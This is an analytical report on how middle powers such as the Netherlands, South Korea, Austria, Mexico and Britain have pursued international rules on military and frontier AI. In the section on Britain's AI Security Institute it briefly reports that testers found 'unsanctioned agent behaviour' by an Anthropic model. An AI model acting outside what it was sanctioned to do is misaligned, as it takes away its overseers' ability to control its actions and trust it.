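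Horowitz and Kahn still see an opportunity for the middle powers that created REAIM, which could use it to help each other adopt AI safely, regardless of how much the United States and China take part. They add that the summits could take over some of the practical training that an American-led declaration on military AI had offered. This would be useful, but less ambitious than setting rules for the armies most likely to use AI in a major war.

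### The Dutch and South Korean resolution

The Netherlands and South Korea brought military AI to the UN General Assembly in autumn 2024. The First Committee approved their resolution by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, so it did not overlap with Austria's work on those weapons.

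Only 31 states sent in their views, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that states have less developed positions on military AI more broadly. The secretary-general nevertheless recommended a dedicated UN process on the subject.

The second resolution, in December 2025, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel and the United States joined Russia and North Korea in voting against. The resolution was a small step. Its main new element was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva, which the UN secretariat estimated would cost about $78,000, excluding some staff costs.

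The sponsors deliberately kept their aims modest. In the debate recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Dutch delegate proposed a "gradual step by step approach" and said that the sponsors did not presume a fixed endpoint. The Dutch government had sounded more ambitious at home, where it said in *Verenigde Naties (VN) nemen Nederlandse AI-resolutie aan* (2024) that the first resolution laid the basis for international norms that countries would have to follow. The vaguer message at the UN probably helped win votes, since a state could support the process without agreeing on where it should lead.

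Russia complained that the text promoted an "exclusively Western approach" based on the idea of responsible use, but the sponsors included Bolivia, Brazil, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines. Russia made a stronger case against the criteria for "responsible" use, which it said humanitarian law does not contain. Iran called the idea ambiguous, and Belarus complained that the text did not define its key concepts. Some of REAIM's Western critics had made similar complaints about the first summit.

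The Geneva meeting of 15 to 17 June 2026 was the first on military AI held under UN auspices. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States stayed away. Participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but agreed on none of them. Russia firmly opposed binding measures. Most participants thought further consultations would be useful, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the next few months considering what the General Assembly should do in the autumn.

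Militaries have used AI in war without waiting for diplomats to agree on rules. Between February and April 2026, US forces used a system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran. There is no sign so far that the summits or resolutions have changed how any major military power uses AI, which would be the most demanding test of their success.

### What the Netherlands and South Korea received

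The clearest gain is control over the agenda. The Netherlands and South Korea, two middle powers, got the UN to commission a report and hold a meeting on military AI, which it had discussed mostly in connection with autonomous weapons. Another state might have done this eventually, since the United States and China had both sponsored resolutions on civilian AI. But neither had taken up military AI in the General Assembly, and the Dutch and South Korean resolution determined what the discussion covered and when it took place.

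REAIM also received some formal recognition. The First Committee voted separately on two paragraphs that Russia criticised for promoting REAIM and other formats it considered not inclusive. No state voted against either paragraph, and Russia had said it would abstain. But some governments still object to initiatives outside the UN.

The two governments have presented the resolutions differently at home. The headline of the Dutch announcement in 2024 called the first one the "Dutch AI resolution", though the text mentioned South Korea. Lee's article on the South Korean foreign ministry's announcement of the 2025 vote was titled *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee* (ROK is the Republic of Korea). Both descriptions are defensible, because the two countries did the work together. But they look like attempts to impress a domestic audience, and Beaumont's argument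 about status suggests that such claims can be useful to a government whether or not foreigners accept them.

South Korea also convened a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, in which around 80 states and observers took part. Its delegate later told the First Committee that this showed broad and growing interest in the issue. But the debate is weak evidence that leading on REAIM had raised South Korea's standing. South Korea could convene the debate because it held a seat on the Council in 2024 and 2025, and Britain and the United States had already convened formal meetings on AI there.

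The closest thing to a reward for the Netherlands has been chairing the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch diplomat, introduced the draft under discussion there in 2024, the year after the first REAIM summit. The public record doesn't show why the parties chose a Dutch chair. They may have trusted the Netherlands more because of its work on REAIM, and they may also have wanted an experienced diplomat whose government had moderate views.

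The Dutch chair got the expert group to adopt a text by consensus in September 2026. Deutschlandfunk's *Killer-Roboter* (2026) reports a campaign director's complaint that several states, including the United States and Russia, had tried to dilute it. According to her, the text covers how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and affirms the need for human control.

Chairing gave the Netherlands more say over the wording of the text, but it also left the Dutch less free to argue in public for what should happen to it. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 states that were ready to move towards negotiations on a new instrument. France, Germany, Norway and Belgium were among them, but the Netherlands was not, presumably because a chair has to look neutral.

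### Austria and the majority in New York

Austria has sponsored a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The First Committee has approved each of them by a wide margin.

| Year | In favour | Against | What the text mainly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | A UN report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | Two days of consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | Completion of the draft elements in Geneva, with negotiations to follow later |
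| 2026 | 163 | 5 | Negotiations on an instrument |

These totals are not good evidence that support fell and then recovered. Delegations miss votes, so a difference of seven or eight means very little. The 2025 text received 156 votes in the committee in November and 164 in the full Assembly a month later, without any major change in governments' positions.

Austria first asked for a report and three years later asked for negotiations, but its majority stayed about the same size. That is better evidence of success than any single vote, because a sponsor would normally expect to lose some support by asking for more. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), the opponents in October 2026 were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. At least three of them are developing or using advanced military AI, so the states that matter most to the norm remain outside the majority.

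Ninety-six states attended the New York consultations of May 2025, the first meeting on autonomous weapons that the UN had mandated at its headquarters. Russia later dismissed the consultations as a limited number of states repeating well-known positions, which seems unfair given that about half the UN's members attended. Bruun and colleagues report that many states welcomed the chance to discuss police use of these weapons and their spread to armed groups, which the Geneva talks largely leave aside because they concentrate on the law of war. But most participants saw the New York meeting as an addition to the Geneva talks, not a replacement for them.

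Support for binding rules has grown. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted 40 countries, including Austria, in favour of new law to ban and restrict autonomous weapons. By November 2026 the figure was close to 100. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it. Austria can claim some of the credit, along with the campaigners, the Red Cross, the UN secretary-general and the many other governments that worked on the issue. The war in Ukraine probably persuaded some states by itself.

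How much Austria has gained from this work is uncertain. Its resolutions have given it a recurring role in New York, but they drew only about 30 co-sponsors, far fewer than the 66 that joined the Dutch and South Korean text. Germany, France and Britain were main sponsors of the broader resolution but not of Austria's, which asked for more. In Geneva, Brazil has been at least as visible as Austria. It spoke for the 42 states in 2025, and reporters quoted its ambassador on the proposal for negotiations in 2026. Austria won its Security Council seat in June 2026, but nothing in the votes indicates that its work on weapons was the reason. Its most plausible gain is credibility on this one subject, because it has asked for the same thing for years and kept asking after the United States turned against it.

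### What the states agreed in Geneva in November 2026

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what would follow the expert group's work, and Austria's majority had no power to settle the matter there. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to launch negotiations on binding rules. After talks that ran past four in the morning on 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to WFTV.

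Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the president of the conference, some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", which suggests that states will end up with something to sign. The agreed word, "elaborate", commits them to writing a text, and the expert group will recommend later whether that text should become a binding protocol to the convention. Since the group works by consensus, the states that blocked a commitment to binding rules in 2026 will be able to do so again.

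Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. She stressed that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed only to keep talking, for the fourteenth year.

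A comparison with earlier mandates gives some support to both sides. In 2021 the parties agreed to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures", and set aside ten days for this in 2022. In 2023 they asked the experts to formulate the "elements of an instrument" without deciding its legal nature. The new mandate calls for the instrument itself and sets a deadline. The parties have therefore made real progress in five years, with Russia, the United States and Israel taking part. But they have made no progress on whether the result will be binding, which has been the main dispute throughout.

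The seven states' initiative failed to win the mandate to negotiate that they wanted. They may still have influenced the result, because a demand for binding negotiations makes a mandate to elaborate look like a reasonable compromise. But the parties might have settled on this wording anyway, since it follows from the previous mandate and the expert group had just finished its text. The Dutch chair's work could explain the outcome at least as well as the seven states' proposal.

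#### Leaving the convention

The seven states could try to negotiate elsewhere, as Canada and Norway did. Human Rights Watch recommended an independent process after the disappointing conference of 2021. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) advised governments that they would have other procedural options if the November conference did not reach consensus on a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Bruun and colleagues mention two alternatives, the General Assembly and a process outside the UN.

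No such process appears to have begun by early December 2026, and the November decision makes one harder to start. In this respect, a weak agreement may have been worse for the seven states than no agreement. If the conference had collapsed, supporters of a treaty could have argued that the Geneva talks could go no further. Instead, it produced a mandate with a set date, and many governments will want to see the result before they put money and goodwill into something else.

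The leading states would have more than enough votes for the UN General Assembly to call a conference, since 163 states backed negotiations. The Assembly called one for the nuclear ban with far fewer supporters. It is less certain that those 163 states would join a treaty. Many of them probably expected the talks to stay in Geneva, with the military powers present, and many states that voted to adopt the nuclear ban have never joined it.

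### Mexico and AI in nuclear command

Mexico introduced the newest of the three UN texts in autumn 2025. It demands that humans keep control and oversight of the systems used to command nuclear weapons, including any that contain AI, until states have eliminated the weapons. The General Assembly adopted it in December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

United Nations records show that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel voted against the text. They are six of the nine states that have or are believed to have nuclear weapons. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it. The remaining opponents were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows these votes, reports in its *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* that some countries under the protection of nuclear-armed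 allies also opposed the text or abstained.

A government that voted against Mexico's text may object to its reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or to the Assembly demanding anything about its command systems, without wanting to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. But the opposition shows how little a majority can do here, because the text needs the support of the nine nuclear-armed governments and six of them opposed it. By contrast, if the Netherlands persuades a hundred countries to test their military AI properly, those countries' armies may become safer.

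The text is also milder than one might expect from the votes against it. It asks states to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures but, as Reaching Critical Will points out, does not rule out putting AI into nuclear command systems. A government could use AI to sort early-warning data, keep a person in charge of the decision and still claim to be following the text.

Others had proposed the idea before Mexico. In June 2025 the UN secretary-general urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision to use the weapons. In September the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, called for a binding agreement to that effect when he presented the REAIM commission's guidelines at the UN, according to WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025). Mexico then turned the idea into a resolution and took it to a vote.

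Others have since made similar demands. Many participants in the Geneva meeting of June 2026 said humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the parties to the nuclear ban treaty urged the same in December. A norm may be spreading, perhaps helped by Mexico's resolution. But most of these states already wanted limits on nuclear weapons, so their agreement is unsurprising.

Mexico received some credit by name, which is harder to find for Austria or the Netherlands. When Egypt explained its votes in the First Committee, its delegate thanked Mexico for "the leadership it demonstrated" on the text and praised how it had handled the work, according to UN Transcripts. This evidence matters because it comes from another government and identifies a particular country and effort. But it is only one speech, in a setting where delegates constantly thank each other, and Egypt gave Mexico nothing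 except the compliment. It would be worth much more if Egypt now consulted Mexico before deciding its position on the next AI text, or backed a Mexican candidate to chair the talks.

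## What have the states that led on the safety of advanced AI achieved and gained?

Mexico's text on nuclear command needed the support of nine governments. A state that wants to make frontier AI safer has to persuade a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, as well as the governments that could restrain them. Britain was the first state to try to lead on this and has kept trying under three prime ministers.

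The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces Britain's work on AI safety to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. That June, Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. Three years later no such regulation exists, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the present government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Britain did start a series of summits and set up an institute that tests AI models. The institute has kept to its original purpose much better than the summits have.

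### The summits change subject

In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted ministers, company heads and researchers at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and agreed to study the risks together. The declaration imposed no obligations, but by signing it the United States and China accepted the same description of the danger. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

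The participants agreed to keep meeting. They did not agree that later hosts would keep to the subject.

| Summit | What the host put first | Main result | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier AI | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, along with innovation and inclusion | Safety promises from 16 companies, and a network of public testing institutes | China, on the ministers' statement |
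| Paris, February 2025 | Jobs, AI in the public interest, energy use and investment | Statement endorsed by about 60 countries | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI and its use in development | Declaration endorsed by more than 80 countries and organisations | None of the leading AI powers |

Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, where safety stayed near the top of the agenda. Sixteen companies promised to publish how they would judge severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks within limits. No government had promised anything so specific at Bletchley. South Korea shares the credit, but it was also leading the REAIM summits on military AI at the time, so it would be hard to say whether any extra standing it gained came from its work on AI safety or on military AI.

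France gave the summit a different focus. President Macron used it to present Europe as a place to build AI and announced €109 billion in investment. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The closing statement, which China and India endorsed, called for inclusive and sustainable AI.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. A British spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of it, but that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. This objection matched what Britain had wanted at Bletchley. But because the United States also refused, many people assumed that Britain was siding with Washington, even though the American complaint was nearly the opposite. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warned that the decision could undercut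 the country's credibility on AI safety. Fifteen months after Bletchley, Britain had so little control over the agenda that it had to choose between endorsing a text that neglected its main concern and looking like an obstacle.

India, the first host from the developing world, achieved its aim of giving poorer countries a larger part in the discussion. Companies also announced large investments in Indian data centres. The United States, China and Britain all endorsed the summit's declaration. Switzerland is due to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

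Each host got a well-attended meeting and a text on its own subject. France and India also got investment, which is easier to measure than status, though companies often delay announcements for such occasions and might have invested anyway. The number of endorsements has roughly tripled since Bletchley, while the texts have covered catastrophic risk less. Part of the growth comes from hosts inviting more participants, but governments also find it easier to endorse wider access to AI than limits on it.

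The summit series succeeded for Britain as an institution, because other countries wanted to host it, but it was effective at promoting a safety norm for only about six months. Britain lost control of the agenda when its turn as host ended, as one would expect when influence comes from a procedural role.

### The institute that tests the models

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, at Bletchley. Its researchers test frontier models, often before public release, to find out whether the models could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. The institute describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. The American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated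 Press story.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud (Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*). The summits had already dropped "safety" from their titles after Bletchley. The institute continued to test AI systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing, from November 2023 onwards.

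The institute may have brought Britain more influence than the summits did. Several governments, including those of Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea, set up similar bodies within about a year of Bletchley. In spring 2026 the British institute extended its partnership with a newer Australian one, and that June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety, according to the AI Security Institute. These actions are stronger evidence of influence than an endorsement would be. But the United States announced its own institute during the week of the Bletchley summit, so governments may have been responding to a shared worry as well as to Britain's example.

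Foreigners also seem to respect the institute's judgement. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, although it was highly uncertain about this. The letter added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In Denmark, a Jyllands-Posten headline described the people who wrote the letter as those who know most about AI safety in the world (Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*). A headline is modest evidence, but it comes from abroad and concerns this one institution, which is not true of the evidence for most British claims of leadership. The same story noted that Britain had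 regulated AI more lightly than the rest of Europe, so the respect for the institute's expertise did not obviously extend to the government's policy.

### Who decides what the institute may test

American companies let British officials test their models under voluntary agreements, which came under pressure from Washington in 2026.

In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. Another speaker in the exchange pointed out that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to foreigners (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the US government lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle power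 AI agency* (2026).

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and gave access only to American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the British institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials feared this was the start of a trend. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises Financial Times reporting.

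Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official as saying this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". That may be true if American testers had previously finished early enough for the British to start before release. The institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch, so the policy did not block all of its pre-release testing.

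By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the US government on the assessments. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that this would continue but said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

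The companies and the US government presumably restored access because the institute's work is useful to them. It found, for example, what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, which Anthropic would want to know about. This influence rests on expertise and has outlasted two changes of prime minister and the summits' shift to other subjects. But the institute needs access to a model to test it, and the White House has shown that it can decide when the institute has that access. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China while treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If the institute pressed the companies harder, it might lose the goodwill its work depends on.

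The dispute also shows that goodwill on one subject may carry over little to another. On 22 September Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, under which a British military taskforce would work with the Pentagon's AI office (The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*). Within three days the press reported the White House's request to hold back models, so the partnership did not protect British access to them. It is also weak evidence that Britain was rewarded for leading on AI safety, because the two countries have cooperated closely on defence for generations.

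### The Carolina Principles

The United States, which held the G20 presidency in 2026, had meanwhile promoted its own text, the Carolina Principles, a set of non-binding guidelines on AI and other new technologies. It invited the G20's technology ministers to Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and on 2 September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that every G20 country had endorsed the principles.

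Under the principles, governments should make rules sector by sector, avoid creating new AI regulators, work closely with companies when vetting new products, and consider the downsides of delaying useful ones, according to Business Standard. They should also let companies test technologies under relaxed rules, with supervision and some risk management (Ámbito's *Qué dicen los “Principios de Carolina”, el documento firmado por el G20*). A longer ministerial declaration has six headings, including skills, intellectual property, standards and investment, but none mentions safety (InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026)).

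Unanimity in a group that includes China, Russia and the European Union is unusual, and Lutnick said it had taken an "enormous amount of work". But the text required hardly any member to change its policies. Most members have no AI regulator and no plans for one. The EU already has an AI law and an office to enforce it, so a recommendation against new bodies affected it little. After the meeting, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, still said that governments had to coordinate against new threats, such as attacks by rogue AI models. A norm that mainly requires governments to refrain from regulating will always be easier to agree on than one that requires them or their companies to give something up.

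The United States has not consistently taken a light-touch approach itself. Three months before the meeting, it cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. It also reviews the most powerful systems before release, although this testing is voluntary.

The United States has mostly gained a text it can quote. If another government proposes an international AI regulator, American diplomats can point out that the whole G20 has advised against new regulatory bodies, which could be useful in 2027. But the principles have not made other countries notably more deferential. Less than three weeks after Chapel Hill, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would seek global principles and standards for frontier AI through the same G20. The United States' great influence over AI comes from its companies and export controls, and it would have had both without any principles.

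As of 5 December 2026, the leaders were due to adopt the text formally at their summit near Miami later that month. Officials expect no separate session on technology, and expect the war in Ukraine to dominate because Trump has invited Russia, according to a summary of a Politico analysis by the Greek news site Enikos. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda.

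### China's new organisation

China has concentrated on countries that worry about being left behind. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI skills and infrastructure. More than 140 states, including the United States, co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote.

A year later China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. The organization will have its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Safety is therefore only one of its purposes, and it is unclear how much safety will matter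 in practice.

The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia are among the Asian members. None of the members named in these reports belongs to the EU or NATO. The signing was the first formal step, and such agreements usually take effect only after enough signatories ratify them.

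The drop from 140 co-sponsors to 29 founders resembles what happened to the military AI summits when their texts became more demanding. Joining an organisation based in Shanghai may also annoy Washington. In August Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to countries that had signed an American statement on AI. According to Brookings, the draft said that Pax Silica, a separate American-led pact on AI supply chains, was incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The draft did not name China, and Reuters could not find out whether the department had sent it. Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation.

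If the organisation gets going, China will have a permanent headquarters, which no summit host has had, and the host country can shape the agenda and staff for years. Guterres's attendance also gave the project some recognition. It is harder to show that China has won anyone over, because many of the founders already had close ties with Beijing. American hostility suggests that Washington takes the organisation seriously, but the United States also objected to a UN panel that no rival controlled.

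China endorsed the Carolina Principles less than two months after the signing in Shanghai. It could argue that the two are consistent because an organisation for cooperation is not a regulator. Either way, endorsing the American text did not make China abandon its own project, which suggests that such endorsements have limited value.

### A panel without a leader

No single state leads the UN's scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 after talks that Costa Rica and Spain co-chaired. The UN Secretary-General's officials and two UN agencies picked 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 for three-year terms. Most are AI experts, including two from China, and the panel also includes the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa (AP).

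Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the list of members for the UN panel. Ukraine abstained because the panel includes a Russian specialist in AI regulation. The Europeans, Russia and China all voted in favour, which they might not have done if one of them had sponsored it. Russia and China had rejected the pledge on anti-satellite missiles partly because the United States proposed it, and a panel chosen through the UN avoids that problem.

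The panel is supposed to inform governments without telling them what to do, so the best it can achieve is a shared understanding of the risks. It has no testing laboratory like Britain's, and it will depend on what companies choose to publish or share. No government has staked its reputation on the panel, so none has a special reason to defend it if the companies refuse to cooperate.

The panel is also useful for judging whether norms need an ambitious sponsor. Costa Rica and Spain got the new institution through the UN General Assembly, but few people outside the UN connect it with either country. The initiative seems to have succeeded so far while bringing the two countries almost nothing. It may even have succeeded partly because they were not trying to gain much.

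### The Manchester Compact

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and has said he underestimated how quickly AI would become important. An official told Politico that Burnham "didn't give a damn" about AI when he took office. Warnings about AI kept accumulating after his September speech at the UN, and in late November a cyberattack apparently carried out with AI tools disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a tipping point where it could improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its leaders on 27 and 28 November 2027.

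10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out four safeguards.

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

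The second and third safeguards are the most practical because an outsider can check whether a company reported an incident or admitted an inspector. They also suit Britain, whose institute already does the kind of checking the third describes. The first is the most important and the hardest to promise, because the institute itself has warned that current techniques may not work on more capable systems. Nobody would refuse to endorse the fourth, and it probably helps reassure governments that Britain is not only concerned with disasters.

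At the UN, Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" that could repeat the G20's approach to the 2008 financial crisis (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026)). The G20 used small working groups to settle principles that each country then put into effect. But the large economies were already losing money in 2008 and all wanted the losses to stop, whereas the two strongest members each hope to win a race in AI. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

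Under the G20's consensus rule, the United States or China could block the compact. Officials who spoke to Politico described two ways to deal with this. The first is to start with technical standards that companies could largely police themselves and leave any formal agreement until later. The institute is due to publish proposals for such standards before the Miami summit. The second is to build something like a "coalition of the willing". One person familiar with the plans said a deal would be a huge victory for the middle powers.

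A coalition without the United States and China would resemble the landmine treaty, but the states that gave up landmines had mines to destroy or armies that might have used them. Countries without frontier AI developers would have very little to give up, and they could not promise that anyone else would keep humans in control.

Britain also has only a few months to explain what it wants. Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, told Politico that the leaders' representatives usually settle the outline of a summit's agreement in meetings between December and March. Burnham said that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. A member of parliament from his own party called the approach a mess and said that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said that the four principles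 needed a lot of work. Burnham's team had reportedly finished them over the weekend before the hearing.

### Can Britain lead without the computing power?

People who doubt British leadership usually do so because the country does not build frontier AI. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Britain has announced £1.6 billion for its own AI companies and hardware. Brookings expects five American companies to spend over 300 times as much, more than $700 billion, on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. It argues that no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole industry, and that European governments that regulate AI without being able to build it are only managing their dependence.

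This doubt is stronger on some points than on others. Britain can test a model without having the money to train one, and its institute has a larger budget than the American body that does similar work. But Britain cannot replace a model that Washington withholds, and it could not easily threaten anything in return. Its main asset is knowledge, which its partners can accept and then ignore. By contrast, the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and South Korea makes much of the memory, so either could in principle put pressure on the American industry, although Brookings advises against it.

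Supporters answer that rules matter too. Chatham House argues that leadership in regulation and governance could raise a middle power's standing, though the superpowers' dominance limits how far. The British record so far supports only part of this argument. Britain's AI institute has raised the country's standing among people who work on AI safety, but the government still has no binding rules to show other countries. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in October that Britain was well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines. Smith knows the field, but Microsoft would be subject to any resulting guidelines and may prefer a cooperative British approach to a stricter one.

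Britain has the soft power to bring AI companies to a meeting, but attending commits them to very little. On 4 December King Charles hosted executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon at Buckingham Palace to launch a set of principles for AI. Under the principles, those who build and use AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but the principles are not intended to become regulation. Anthropic sent its regional policy chief, having sent its head of global affairs to the king's previous meeting in September (The National).

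The technical standards may be a better test of Britain's influence than the compact itself. If American developers adopt a British method for reporting incidents or checking a model, Britain will have changed the behaviour of the organisations that matter most, even if the leaders in Manchester sign something vague. But the standards could also just describe what developers already do, so someone needs to record each company's current practices before the standards come out.

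## What makes a leading state credible, and what undoes it?

When Britain asks the G20 to keep humans in control of AI, other governments have to judge whether Britain would still follow that rule when it became inconvenient. A government that planned to cheat could make the same request, so other states have reason to look at what a leading state has given up or spent.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that shows a state is sincere because an insincere state would lose more than it gained by doing it. Suppose a government lets foreign inspectors examine its military AI, losing 5 in money and secrets, and other states then believe its promises. A sincere government gains 8 from their trust because it wants the agreement that trust makes possible. An insincere one gains only 3, from the good publicity. The sincere government therefore invites the inspectors, for a net gain of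 3, while the insincere one refuses because it would lose 2.

Inviting inspectors distinguishes sincere governments from insincere ones only if the burden of inspection is less than what a sincere government gains by inviting them and more than what an insincere one gains. If the burden is too light, both will invite inspectors and outsiders will learn nothing about who is sincere. If it is too heavy, neither will. Voting for a General Assembly resolution places almost no burden on a government, so it proves little about the government's sincerity.

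The example assumes that a cheat gains less than an honest state from being believed. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe a case in which the cheat gains more. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive American government would have the most to gain from being trusted, because its rivals would leave it alone until it could dominate them. If a cheat gains 12 from being believed and an honest state gains 8, the cheat would accept any sacrifice that the honest state would.

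A penalty that falls only on a state that cheats works better in that case. Suppose the state puts down a deposit of 20, which it loses if others catch it breaking its promise. A sincere state gets the deposit back. An insincere one gains 12 but loses the 20 if caught, so cheating leaves it worse off on average if the chance of getting caught is above 60 percent. Patell and Guest consider such deposits among the more promising signals, though governments have little experience with them. States usually stake only their reputation, which matters less to a state that expects to become too strong to need anyone's trust.

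Most states that lead on AI rules face less suspicion. Austria could not dominate anyone by pretending to worry about autonomous weapons, so few governments have reason to doubt its sincerity. But Austria gives up little by sponsoring resolutions, so other states can't tell from them what it would do if its own army wanted the weapons.

Even a costly signal can fail if its audience doesn't take it seriously. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) found that political leaders judging an adversary's intentions sometimes ignored costly signals and relied on their own expectations and vivid impressions, while intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's weapons. Soviet scientists similarly disbelieved Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, although it was genuine.

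### What a leading state could do

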